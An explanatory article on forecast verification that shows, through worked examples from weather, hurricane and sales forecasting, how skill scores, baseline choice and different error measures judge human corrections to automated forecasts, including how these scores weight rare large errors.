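# Scoring human corrections to automated forecasts: skill scores, baselines and the weight of rare errors

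## Automated forecasts, human corrections and what a score compares

Many forecasts in weather offices, flood centres and sales departments now start as the output of a computer program, which a person either passes on or changes first. Forecast verification, the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened, provides scores for judging whether these changes improved the forecasts. The result can depend on what the changed forecast is compared with, and on how much weight the score gives a few large or harmful errors relative to many small ones.

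In September 2020, thick wildfire smoke lay over Washington State and Oregon. An automated forecast for Sunday the 13th put the high at Spokane, in eastern Washington, at 87°F, but the temperature reached only 67°F. The forecast came from Model Output Statistics, which refines a weather model's output using statistical relationships between past model runs and past observations at each station. The University of Washington's *Cooler Temperatures from the Smoke of September* explains that these forecasts mostly did not account for smoke, which blocks sunlight and cools the ground. A government meteorologist gave much the same account in Spokane Public Radio's *Expected Smoke Relief Will Take Its Time Getting Here*, saying the models had run almost 20 degrees too hot.

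Human forecasters were changing such numbers that weekend. Mass (2020), in *Smoke Has Caused Temperature Forecasts to Go Crazy Plus An Update*, noted on the 12th that his phone gave Portland 79°F and Eugene 82°F, but he thought neither city would get out of the 60s. He wrote, before the day's highs were known, that the National Weather Service had reasonable forecasts because its staff were "manually correcting the model predictions". ForecastWatch's *Western fires contribute to significant forecast inaccuracy* later compared one-day-ahead forecasts from the Weather Service and two commercial providers in five cities. All of them ran too warm from 8 September, some by more than 20°F. There was "some evidence" that the Weather Service began to allow for smoke on the 12th, which the commercial providers did not. So the forecasters probably beat the models, but only after several days of smoke.

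### Baselines, corrections and why people make them

A baseline is the forecast against which another is compared, here the automated forecast of 87°F that the human started from. A correction, also called an adjustment or override, is the change a person makes to the baseline before the forecast is used. For illustration, suppose a forecaster in Spokane had cut the figure to 72°F. With an observed temperature of 67°F, a score would compare the baseline's error of 20 degrees with the corrected forecast's error of 5. An office that keeps only its final forecasts and the observations cannot make this comparison because it also requires the baseline.

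US weather offices are meant to start their gridded forecasts from the National Weather Service's *National Blend of Models*, a calibrated mixture of many models' output. Meteorologists often score forecasts against weaker baselines, such as persistence (no change from the latest observation) or climatology (the long-term average). A skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's, so the same forecast scores higher against a weak baseline than against a strong one.

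The best reason to correct a forecast is information that the model lacks. Smoke was one example. Another is the broken leg in the psychologist Paul Meehl's example, a fact outside the formula that decides the outcome. For business forecasts, OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of a forecasting textbook, lists promotions, holidays, large sporting events and recent news not yet reflected in the data.

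Forecasters also correct for known faults in the model. Its handling of smoke was one of these well before 2020. Zhang (2016) described a smoke event in June 2015 during which daytime highs in the upper Midwest fell 2–5°C, a drop that had not been forecast. In August 2020, a forecaster for southeastern South Dakota wrote that they had lowered the highs by 1 to 3 degrees because colleagues in Rapid City thought smoke might have kept temperatures 2–4 degrees below expectation (National Weather Service, 2020).

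But known faults eventually get fixed. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-70* (2026) announced a repair to the National Blend, which had produced "anomalous" temperature values, mainly in the transitional seasons and near coasts. A forecaster who kept subtracting the old error after the repair would correct for it twice.

People also adjust computer forecasts for reasons that have little to do with the weather or the market. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, review the research on these motives. People see patterns in random movements. They discount a forecast whose reasoning is less clear to them than their own, and adjusting it can give them a sense of ownership or help to justify their role. They also lose trust in an algorithm after a rare large error, even when its usual performance doesn't justify this, so one failure can lead to a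 long run of needless changes to forecasts that were fine. Most of the evidence in that part of the review comes from laboratory studies, which are better at showing that these tendencies exist than at showing how often each one leads to a change in a working office. According to OTexts, practitioners adjust forecasts much more often than they should.

### Scores for quantities, warnings and probabilities

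When the forecast is a quantity, its error is the forecast minus the observation. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors, and the mean squared error averages their squares. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site by a working group of meteorologists, demonstrates both on ten temperature forecasts with errors of 6, 2, −3, 2, 4, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −1°C.

- Mean absolute error: the sizes add up to 28, and 28 / 10 = 2.8°C.
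- Mean squared error: the squares add up to 100, and 100 / 10 = 10 squared degrees.

The average of the same errors with their signs included is only 0.8°C, because warm and cold errors partly cancel. This average is called the bias, and ForecastWatch measured it during the smoke.

Squaring errors gives more weight to corrections of large errors. In the invented Spokane case, lowering the forecast from 87°F to 72°F reduces the absolute error by 15 degrees and the squared error by 400 − 25 = 375 squared degrees. A correction that reduces a 2-degree error to 1 degree removes 1 degree and 3 squared degrees. Matching the Spokane correction would take 15 of these small corrections on absolute error and 125 on squared error. JWGFVR notes that a score that penalizes large errors this heavily can be right for users who particularly want to avoid them, but it may also encourage forecasters to be overly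 cautious.

A warning is a yes-or-no forecast, and there are four ways it can turn out. An event with a warning is a hit, an event without one is a miss, a warning with no event is a false alarm, and a quiet day with no warning is a correct negative. The same site offers a made-up year of rain forecasts:

| | Rain fell | No rain fell |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: rain | 82 hits | 38 false alarms |
| Forecast: no rain | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives |

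The share of correct forecasts is (82 + 222) / 365, or 83%. The hit rate is 82 / (82 + 23), or 78%, and the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event followed, is 38 / (82 + 38), or 32%. The share correct is a poor guide when events are rare. Someone who never forecast rain would be right on 260 of these 365 days (71%), and on nearly 99% of days in a desert with five wet days a year. Anyone can raise the hit rate by warning more often. When a person overrides a "no" with a "yes", the override turns either a miss into a hit or a correct negative into a false alarm. Counting only the hits leaves out the false alarms, so every such override looks harmless.

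Probability forecasts need their own scores, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over cases. Lower scores are better. Suppose an automated system gives fog a 30% chance and a forecaster raises this to 60%. If fog forms, the correction lowers the score for that morning from (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If no fog forms, it raises the score from 0.09 to 0.36. Either forecast can score better on a single morning, so it takes a long run of forecasts to find out whether the system or the forecaster gives better probabilities.

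The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For the 60% forecast, the penalty is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if fog forms and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if it does not. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when a nearly certain forecast is wrong. If a forecaster gives fog a 99% chance and none forms, the Brier penalty is 0.98, just under its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. The logarithmic penalty has no maximum, and it would be infinite if the forecaster had said 100%.

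Both scores are strictly proper, as the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) records. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines the term for yes-or-no events. For an event with probability *p*, a score is proper if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than *p*, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by stating what they believe.

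*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works out the expected Brier penalty for someone who believes an event has a 60% chance and says so: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24. Saying 80% instead raises the penalty to 0.28, and saying 100% raises it to 0.40. In general, stating *x* while believing *p* adds (*x* − *p*)² to the expected penalty, so overstating and understating the probability both increase it.

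Absolute error is a good measure for temperatures, but it rewards false certainty when applied to the same probabilities. If a forecaster believes the probability is 60%, forecasting 60% has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while forecasting 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. A forecaster who fully agreed with an automated 60% would therefore score better on average by changing it to 100%, and users would receive a worse forecast. Issuing a forecast that differs from one's belief to get a better score is called hedging, and *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019), on the scoring of influenza forecasts, presents propriety as the condition that removes the incentive. Strictness also matters, because a score that checks only whether the probability fell on the right side of 50% is proper but treats 51% and 99% alike, so a correction from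 one to the other would not change the score.

### Quality and value

All of these scores measure agreement between forecasts and outcomes, which is one of three kinds of goodness that the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). He called them consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment), quality (it matches what happened) and value (it benefits people who use it to make decisions). Proper scores measure quality and give forecasters no incentive to depart from their own judgment, but they do not measure value. Brooks and Doswell (1996) restated Murphy's scheme and included losses to users as well as benefits under value.

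A high-quality forecast can have little value, or the reverse, and JWGFVR gives examples of both. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, yet a forecaster writing the public forecast may find it very useful. Murphy reported that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises if quality is measured too narrowly.

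Failing to forecast fog at an airport can be so costly that deliberate over-forecasting may be justified, despite the false alarms, even though squared-error scores will penalise it harshly. A forecaster who changes many automated "no fog" forecasts to "fog" could therefore lower their measured quality while raising their value. The forecasts would also lose consistency, because they would no longer state what the forecaster thinks. One solution is for the forecaster to give an honest probability, say 20%, and for the airport to act on it at that level.

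### Rare events, rare errors and severe harm

ForecastWatch called the 2020 fires a "black swan" and asked when human forecasters should step in. Discussions of such "tail cases" conflate three things: a rare event, an error the baseline rarely makes, and an error that causes severe harm. These sometimes overlap, but someone who is good at catching one may not be good at catching the others.

An automated forecast can handle a rare event well. Settelmaier's *Oct27th DFW NBM/GEFS large-spread Case Study* recounts that on 21 October one year, when recent highs at Dallas–Fort Worth had been in the low 80s, a National Weather Service employee heard from his Alexa speaker that the high on the 27th would be 39°F. Several people laughed, but the high that day was 40°F by daylight and 41°F in the evening. A model that forecast 107°F for a record high of 108°F would also have handled a rare event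 well. On such days the automated baseline needs no correction, and a human corrector risks making it worse because the forecast looks absurd. Raising the 39°F forecast to a plausible-looking 60°F would have created an error of about 20 degrees.

Large forecast errors also occur in unremarkable weather. In May 2026 the official forecast for Seattle was 76°F on a Tuesday and 72°F the next day, but the highs were 66°F and 57°F, which was cool for the season. Mass (2026), in *Major Forecast Failure*, attributes the error to a layer of low cloud, which is frequent there in late spring and early summer and which most models tend to mix away. Mass (2025) had described a similar failure over two days of the previous summer, when Seattle reached 73°F and 70°F after forecasts as high as the low 80s. Such errors are rare over the whole year but much less rare on days when low cloud is likely, which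 makes them a good target for correction. After the May 2026 error, Mass called for forecasters to intervene more, or for better statistical corrections in low-cloud periods.

Rare errors sometimes coincide with rare events. Bay Nature describes a Labor Day weekend in the San Francisco Bay Area when the models correctly predicted a hot pattern that might set records. The forecasters did not foresee that east winds, blowing slightly stronger than forecast, would push the cooling sea air far offshore.

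The harm a forecast error does depends more on the user's circumstances than on the size of the error. The 20-degree miss in Spokane probably did most residents little harm, since the smoke was already a reason to stay indoors. In April 2008 a strong cold front reached Boise, Idaho, after a warm spell had brought many plants into bloom, and Barker reports in *Catching Up To a Big Temperature Change* that there was much concern for fruit trees and sprinkler systems. The official forecasts were particularly good in the last two days, after earlier forecasts had been less accurate about the size of the change. If they had instead predicted a low of 33°F for a night that fell to 27°F, growers might have left blossom unprotected and lost fruit. The same error in January, when the trees were dormant, would have done growers little harm, yet both would be recorded as errors of six degrees.

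## Skill scores and the choice of baseline

A skill score puts a forecast on a scale where zero means no better than the baseline and one means perfect. JWGFVR gives the general formula:

skill = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

In the made-up year of rain forecasts, 304 of the 365 were correct, and someone who never forecast rain would have been correct 260 times. Skill against that baseline is (304 − 260) / (365 − 260), or 42%. Someone who issued the same number of rain forecasts on random days would have been correct about 209 times, and skill against that baseline is 61%.

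When the score is an error, the perfect score is zero, which leaves the simpler form that the US National Hurricane Center uses, as a percentage:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline's error − forecast's error) / baseline's error

A skill score depends on the error measure as well as the baseline, and it means little unless the reader knows both. Over the last nine days of JWGFVR's temperature example, the forecasts' absolute errors total 22°C and those of persistence total 41°C, so the skill is 46%. With squared errors, the totals are 64 and 249 and the skill is 74%, largely because persistence missed by 8 and 9 degrees on two of those days.

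### The Hurricane Center's "no-skill" baselines

Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center forecasts the centre position and strongest winds of each active tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, up to five days ahead. After the season, staff compare these forecasts with the "best track", a reconstruction of each storm from all the available data. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles. Intensity error is the absolute difference in wind speed, in knots.

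*National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the Center's two baselines. For track, the Center uses CLIPER5 (short for climatology and persistence), a statistical model based on the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, which for the Atlantic are those of 1931–2004. It has no information about the current state of the atmosphere. The equivalent for intensity is Decay-SHIFOR5, which also weakens the storm wherever the CLIPER5 track crosses land. The Center treats the errors of these models as the "no-skill" level, though setting up a CLIPER run takes some expertise, according to a footnote in the report.

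These baselines are weak, but they are harder to beat at some lead times than at others. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official track forecasts had a skill of 52% at 12 hours, 72% at 48 hours and 63% at 120 hours, while their average error grew throughout, from 20 to 162 nautical miles. PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2024?* explains why skill rises and then falls. Persistence does well over the first day but poorly from one to three days, because hurricanes seldom keep a straight line and a constant speed for that long. Beyond three days, CLIPER5 relies more on climatology, which is harder to beat at long range. The peak at two days therefore comes partly from the baseline and doesn't show that forecasters are at their best two days out.

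The skill score also depends on the baseline's inputs. CLIPER5 can start from forecasters' real-time estimates of the storm's position and motion or from the best track. The best-track version has substantially lower errors, so a forecast scored against it will show less skill. The Center uses real-time inputs for recent seasons, since forecasters had nothing better at the time. It uses best-track inputs for long historical records, where real-time inputs are often missing, so skill figures from the two kinds of record are not comparable.

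### Raw error and skill in the 2025 season

Skill scores divide by a baseline because some years are harder to forecast than others. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest total on record, and the Center's intensity forecasts had much larger errors than usual. The table gives the figures from Cangialosi and colleagues, with the 2020–2024 averages in brackets.

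| Lead time | Official error (knots) | Decay-SHIFOR5 error (knots) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 13.7 (10.0) | 23.1 (16.5) | 41% (39%) |
| 72 hours | 15.8 (10.9) | 31.6 (19.2) | 50% (43%) |
| 96 hours | 17.5 (12.4) | 35.4 (21.4) | 51% (42%) |
| 120 hours | 20.4 (13.6) | 37.8 (19.9) | 46% (32%) |

At lead times of 60 to 120 hours, the official errors were 41–50% above the five-year mean. Yet skill stayed near its all-time high, because the baseline's errors at those lead times had grown even more, by 58–90%. The Center missed its formal performance target for the 48-hour intensity error in 2025, with an error of 13.7 knots against a target of 10. The report attributes the miss mainly to rapid intensification, a rise in a storm's strongest winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. There were 23 such episodes, which made up about a tenth of all the forecasts.

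The baseline error was 23.1 knots, so an official error of 10 knots would have required a skill of 57%, but the average over the previous five years was 39%. Whether the Center meets a fixed target in knots depends a good deal on which storms occur.

An easy season, by contrast, can lower forecast errors with little gain in skill. In the eastern North Pacific, the 12-hour track error in 2025 was 17% below the five-year mean, but CLIPER5's error was also 15% below its own mean, so skill rose only from 41.4% to 42.6%.

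Skill scores can also overcorrect for a difficult year. At 120 hours in the Atlantic, skill rose from 32% to 46% in a year when official errors were 50% larger than usual. The baseline, Decay-SHIFOR5, is built on the behaviour of past storms, so it is likely to do especially badly when several storms strengthen explosively, whereas forecasters have live guidance that picks up some of these cases. Part of the rise may therefore reflect very poor baseline forecasts that year, and the rise is based on only 64 forecasts.

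### Which baseline is fair to the forecaster?

Some critics, whom Cangialosi and colleagues do not name, have argued that the Center should not use CLIPER5 and Decay-SHIFOR5 because they are poor measures of forecast difficulty. These critics recommended a model consensus as the baseline, particularly for judging forecasters. A consensus combines the output of several models, most simply by averaging it.

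The Center's reply relies on its own unpublished study covering 1990–2009. CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the variance in yearly average official track error at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. For intensity, Decay-SHIFOR5's errors explained 50–69% at all lead times. The Center concludes that the two models remain "suitable, if imperfect" baselines over a season or longer, but are probably less useful for small samples such as a single storm.

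An explained variance of 67% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82, so at 24 hours the forecasters mostly did badly in the same years as CLIPER5. At 120 hours the correlation is only about 0.48, and it must rest on nine seasons at most, because the first five-day forecasts were in 2001, according to the National Hurricane Center's chronology. Official forecasts were also improving for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the storms, which would have lowered the explained variance. On difficulty, the reply is therefore reasonable for short-range tracks and for intensity, but weak for long-range tracks.

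Even a baseline that measured difficulty perfectly could give the forecaster credit for everything the models contributed, so it would not be enough for judging forecasters. The *2010 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Franklin, 2011) found that the skill of official Atlantic track forecasts in 2010 was on average very close to that of the consensus models. Measured against a consensus, their skill would therefore have been close to zero. The 48-hour track forecasts of 2025 had a skill of 74% against CLIPER5, 18% against one consensus and 6% against another that weights its member models by past performance.

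A consensus is also an imperfect baseline because it keeps changing. The Center reviews the make-up of its consensus models before each season, and the component models improve. If the models and the official forecasts improved at the same rate, skill against the consensus would stay flat for decades even as public warnings got steadily better. The Center has not revised CLIPER5 since 2005, so skill measured against it can show that progress. The critics seem right that a consensus is the better baseline for judging forecasters, and the Center seems right that CLIPER5 is better for comparing seasons, so an office could publish both figures.

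### Separating the correction from the model

Suppose that over the same set of cases climatology has an average error of 100, an automated model 30, and a human who corrects the model 28.5. The skill scores are:

- model against climatology: 1 − 30/100 = 70%
- human against climatology: 1 − 28.5/100 = 71.5%
- human against model: 1 − 28.5/30 = 5%

The 5% skill score against the model measures the human's correction, whereas the 71.5% against climatology measures the finished forecast and comes almost entirely from the model. If the correction had raised the error from 30 to 33, the skill against climatology would still have been 67%, but the skill against the model would have been −10%.

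The three figures are linked. One minus a skill score is the ratio of two errors, the share of the baseline's error that remains, and these ratios multiply because the model's error cancels:

28.5/100 = (30/100) × (28.5/30)

(1 − 0.715) = (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.05)

Rearranging this gives the skill of the correction from two published skill scores that share a weak baseline. It is the difference between the scores divided by the share of climatology's error that the model left: (0.715 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.05. Subtracting the scores gives 1.5 percentage points, which understates the correction because it is a share of all of climatology's error, most of which the model had already removed. The calculation is valid only if both scores use the same cases and the same kind of error.

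Businesses usually report the difference in error and leave out the division. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, a vendor's design for a drug-sales forecasting system, define forecast value added as the loss at an earlier stage of forecasting minus the loss after a later adjustment:

forecast value added = baseline's error − corrected forecast's error

Here the value added is 30 − 28.5 = 1.5, in the units of the error, and dividing by the baseline's error of 30 gives back the 5%. Differences are convenient because they add up across stages. The model removed 70 units of climatology's error and the human removed another 1.5, for a total of 71.5. But 1.5 units may be a big improvement for a product that sells 20 a month and negligible for one that sells 20,000, so value added in raw units is hard to compare between products.

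### Why skill against a strong baseline is unstable

A good model leaves a human little error to remove, so skill against it tends to be small. It is also more sensitive to which cases are scored. Suppose that a slightly different set of cases had given the human an average error of 30.5 instead of 28.5, with the other two errors unchanged. Skill against climatology would have fallen only from 71.5% to 69.5%, but skill against the model would have fallen from 5% to −2%, indicating that the human had made the forecasts worse instead of better. This sensitivity increases as the model improves. With a model error of 3, a change of half a unit in the human's error moves the skill by 17 percentage points.

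The extreme case is skill computed from a single forecast. If the model misses a temperature by half a degree and the corrected forecast misses it by 2 degrees, the skill for that day is 1 − 2/0.5 = −300%, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. If the model is exactly right, the ratio is undefined. A good correction cannot earn an equally large positive score, because skill can never exceed 100%. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, point out that such ratios can have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous values dominate the average.

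JWGFVR warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples, and that the Brier skill score needs larger samples for rarer events. It also notes that the Brier skill score, unlike the Brier score, is not strictly proper. An office that wants honest probabilities from its staff is probably better off grading them on the plain difference between their Brier score and the baseline's over many cases.

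The stronger baseline is still the better choice for judging corrections. The 71.5% score against the weaker baseline is stable mainly because much of it has nothing to do with the human. Judging the human requires accepting the less stable score and collecting more cases.

### Matching issue times and cases

The human and the baseline also need to have used the same information. Cangialosi and colleagues give an example from hurricane forecasting. The forecast cycle that begins at 1200 UTC ends with an official forecast at 1500, but the 1200 run of the Global Forecast System, the National Weather Service's main global model, is not ready until about 1600. Scoring the official forecast against that run would compare the forecasters with a model that had newer data than any run available to them.

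The Center uses the previous run, from 0600, and shifts it so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position and strength at 1200. The shifted version, called an "early" model, is available in time, and the Center scores only early models in its report. According to a 2009 presentation from the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP), early models can have very different errors from the runs they come from. The Global Forecast System was known at the time for making storms too weak, but forecasters worked from the shifted version, which allows for the bias in the model's starting point. If the raw run had been the baseline, they would have received credit for fixing a fault that the shift had already dealt with.

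In an office, the mismatch more often inflates the human's score. Suppose statistical software forecasts June sales on 1 May, and a planner adjusts the forecast on 20 May after seeing nearly three weeks of orders. Some of the improvement comes from the planner's judgment and some from the orders, which the software would also have used if someone had rerun it on 20 May. Scoring the adjustment against such a rerun separates the two. The original forecast is still a sensible baseline for deciding whether the company should keep its current process, but only part of the improvement over that baseline is due to the planner.

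Even the definition of lead time can change. Before 1967, the National Hurricane Center counted lead times from the moment it released a forecast. A 24-hour forecast that used data from 1200 UTC and went out at 1600 was valid at 1600 the next day, 28 hours after the data. Today the Center counts from the time of the data, so the same forecast would be valid at 1200 the next day.

The forecasts being compared must also cover the same cases. The official 48-hour track error for the 2025 Atlantic season was 53.4 nautical miles over 148 forecasts, but 49.2 over the 135 for which all the models in the Center's comparison were available. Google DeepMind's ensemble mean, which was missing early in the season, had an error of 41.4 on those 135. That is 16% below the official error on the same cases, but comparing it with the full-season figure would make the difference 22%. For the same reason, Kazemzadeh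 and Naderi require that value added be calculated from forecasts for the same series, made at the same time for the same horizon, and scored against the same actual sales.

### Averaging relative errors

Offices rarely judge corrections on one product or one place, and there is more than one way to combine the results. Take two invented products with equal numbers of forecasts:

| | Model's average error | Corrected average error | Ratio |
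|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Product B | 10 | 20 | 2 |

Dividing the total human error by the total model error gives 120/210 = 0.57, a skill of 43%. Averaging the two ratios of human to model error, 0.5 and 2, gives 1.25, so the corrections look 25% worse than the model. Dividing the model's errors by the human's gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25. Averaging the ratios therefore makes each forecast look 25% worse than the other, which is impossible.

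This happens because a ratio of errors counts doubling as a loss of 1 and halving as a gain of only 0.5. An ordinary average of ratios is therefore biased in favour of whichever forecast is the baseline. Davydenko and Fildes recommend the geometric mean, which treats halving and doubling as equal and opposite. For each product *i*, they divide the mean absolute error of the corrected forecasts by that of the statistical forecasts to get a ratio *r*ᵢ, and weight it by the number of forecasts *n*ᵢ:

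average relative error = exp( Σ *n*ᵢ ln *r*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ )

A geometric mean below 1 means the corrections helped on average, and one minus the mean is the average improvement. For the two invented products the mean is 1, so there was no change on average. The geometric mean also preserves the multiplication rule from the worked example. Adding up the errors before taking the ratio preserves it too, but the ordinary average of ratios does not.

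They tested this on 4,779 adjusted monthly forecasts from a European maker of household and personal-care goods. By their measure, the adjustments reduced the error by 10%. Two common measures based on percentage errors, which divide each error by the actual sales, moved in opposite directions. The mean, after trimming 2% of extreme values, rose from 34.5% to 37.2%, while the median fell from 25.0% to 20.0%. Months with very low sales produce huge percentages that distort the mean, and the median doesn't reflect how large the errors above it are.

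The geometric mean describes the typical product, whatever its volume, so it is not always the right choice. In the invented example, the corrections removed 90 units of error overall, and if every unit costs the company the same, it should care about the 43% figure. Kazemzadeh and Naderi similarly distinguish averages that describe a typical series from pooled measures that reflect total volume, and recommend reporting both.

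A geometric mean of case-by-case error ratios can also hide a rare large error. Suppose the model has an error of 10 in each of ten cases, and the human halves it in nine of them but raises it to 100 in the tenth. The geometric mean of the ten ratios is about 0.67, an improvement of roughly a third, even though the total error has risen from 100 to 145. Davydenko and Fildes show this with two simulated methods whose errors have the same variance. The method with more frequent extreme errors scores about 31% better on the geometric mean.

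Their own measure partly avoids this, because it averages the errors within each product before taking the ratio. If all ten cases belonged to one product, its ratio would be 1.45, which would show the damage. But if each case belonged to a different product, the measure would still show an improvement of a third.

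## How much weight common scores give to rare errors

An ordinary average adds losses instead of multiplying ratios, so it would have revealed the error of 100 that the geometric mean hid. It still gives each kind of error a particular weight, which often determines whether a correction counts as an improvement.

To see the weights, sort the forecasts into types of case, such as ordinary days and days on which the baseline goes badly wrong. If type *k* makes up a share *f*ₖ of all cases, and the correction changes the average loss on those cases by Δ*L*ₖ, then

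change in average score = Σ *f*ₖ × Δ*L*ₖ

The loss is the penalty the score gives a single forecast, such as its absolute or squared error. The formula holds for any score that is an average over cases. A slight deterioration on a common type can therefore outweigh a large improvement on a rare one.

### One thousand forecasts

Suppose an automated temperature forecast is wrong by 2 degrees on 990 days out of 1,000 and by 12 degrees on the other 10. A human corrects all of them. The 990 get slightly worse, with errors of 2.1 degrees, while the errors on the 10 bad days fall by half, to 6 degrees. The changes in the two usual averages are:

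- Mean absolute error: 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 6 = 0.099 − 0.060 = +0.039 degrees.
- Mean squared error: 0.99 × (2.1² − 2²) − 0.01 × (12² − 6²) = 0.406 − 1.080 = −0.674 squared degrees.

| Score | Baseline | Human | Verdict on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5% worse |
| Mean absolute error | 2.100 | 2.139 | 1.9% worse |
| Root mean squared error | 2.32 | 2.17 | 6.4% better |
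| Mean squared error | 5.40 | 4.73 | 12.5% better |

The bad days are 1% of the cases, but they supply 5.7% of the baseline's total absolute error and 26.7% of its total squared error. They don't affect the median, which depends only on the middle of the sorted errors, so the human's median would be the same if the ten errors had been 600 degrees instead of 6. The root mean squared error always ranks two forecasts in the same order as the mean squared error, but taking the root roughly halves the percentage improvement here.

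If a human's corrections reduce the error from 12 degrees to 6 on the 1% of days that are bad, but raise it from 2 to 2.1 on the rest, whether they help overall depends on how much a degree of error matters on a bad day compared with an ordinary one. If it matters *w* times as much, the human breaks even when 0.01 × 6 × *w* = 0.99 × 0.1, which gives *w* = 1.65. Under mean absolute error *w* is 1, so the human loses. Under squared error *w* depends on the size of the errors. Going from 12 degrees to 6 removes 108 squared degrees, or 18 per degree of improvement, while going from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.41, or 4.1 per degree of harm. A degree on a bad day therefore counts about 4.4 times as much, and the human wins. Raising the errors to a power between one and two gives intermediate weights, and the human breaks even at a power of about 1.34.

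Many users would probably give a degree of error a weight above 1.65 when the forecast is already badly wrong. For them, mean absolute error leads to the wrong conclusion about this human. But squared error bases its weight only on the size of the error, so it would apply the same 4.4 for a fruit grower in blossom season and for someone who stayed indoors.

Which forecast scores better also depends on how often bad days occur. If 17 of the 1,000 days had been bad instead of 10, the human would have scored better on mean absolute error too.

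### Correcting only the bad cases

If the human instead leaves the 990 ordinary forecasts alone and halves only the ten large errors, mean absolute error falls to 2.04 degrees, an improvement of 2.9%, and mean squared error falls to 4.32, an improvement of 20%. The median does not change. In the first version, the human removed 60 degrees of error in total from the ten bad days but added a tenth of a degree to each of the 990 ordinary forecasts, or 99 degrees in total.

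Choosing which forecasts to change can matter as much as choosing how far to change them, but the human doesn't need to pick out the bad days perfectly. Halving the large error on a bad day removes 6 degrees of absolute error and each needless change adds 0.1, so it takes 60 needless changes to cancel the gain from one bad day. Someone who recognised only four of the ten bad days and needlessly changed 100 ordinary forecasts would still reduce the total error by 14 degrees.

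A single average does not show whether a person corrects poorly or corrects too often. JWGFVR warns that pooling different kinds of case can hide differences in performance and bias the result towards the most common conditions, such as days with no severe weather. It suggests splitting the cases by season, region or intensity, as long as each group has enough cases. For the first human, the split would show a loss of 0.1 degrees on 990 days and a gain of 6 degrees on 10 days, which is much more useful than "1.9% worse". Reporting only the ten bad days would be a mistake, though, because scoring only extreme cases rewards exaggeration.

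Giving large errors more weight does not necessarily produce bolder forecasts. Suppose that on a certain kind of day the baseline is exactly right nine times in ten and 12 degrees too low the tenth time, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be. Leaving the baseline unchanged minimises mean absolute error, at 1.2 degrees. Adding 1.2 degrees every time minimises mean squared error, lowering it from 14.4 to 12.96, but raises mean absolute error to 2.16 degrees. Adding the full 12 degrees every time would make both scores worse.

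Weather models that learn from data can face the same incentive. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) added yes-or-no scores to a benchmark for weather models in *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts*. They note that such scores have the advantage of not rewarding models for minimising average error with unrealistically smooth forecasts. In the series they plotted, the data-driven models' forecasts at longer lead times tended to be smoother and less skilful than those of physical models.

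### Very small probabilities

With probabilities, the two types of case are those where the event happens and those where it does not. Suppose the true chance of a flood on a given day is 0.001, and the automated system forecasts exactly that. A human then lowers the forecast to 0.0001. The table shows how this changes the Brier and logarithmic penalties, where a positive number means a worse score.

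| | Frequency | Change in Brier penalty | Change in logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.001 | +0.0018 | +2.30 |
| No flood | 0.999 | −0.00000099 | −0.00090 |
| Expected change | | +0.0000008 | +0.0014 |

Both scores rate the system's forecast as better, as proper scores must. But the human's mistake raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.08%, while it raises the expected logarithmic penalty by 18%.

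Suppose the true probability of a flood on a given day is 0.1% and a human forecasts 0.01%. The expected Brier penalty for this error depends only on the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.0009. Changing a correct 50% to 50.09% would add the same penalty, although almost nobody would care about that change, whereas the flood forecast is too low by a factor of ten. Over a million such days, the true probability implies about 1,000 floods and the human's implies 100. Someone who used the human's forecast to decide the height of a flood wall could make a very expensive mistake that the Brier score barely penalizes. Forecasting zero would add only 0.000001 to the expected Brier penalty, but the logarithmic penalty would become infinite with the first flood.

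Dividing the Brier score by that of a constant base-rate forecast, as the Brier skill score does, still gives rare errors little weight. For the flood forecasts, the division turns 0.0000008 into a loss of skill of 0.0008, which would disappear in rounding. Without the division, the average Brier score goes to zero as events become rarer, even for a forecaster who knows only the base rate. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, use the Brier skill score alongside the logarithmic score for forecasts of strong wind and heavy rain.

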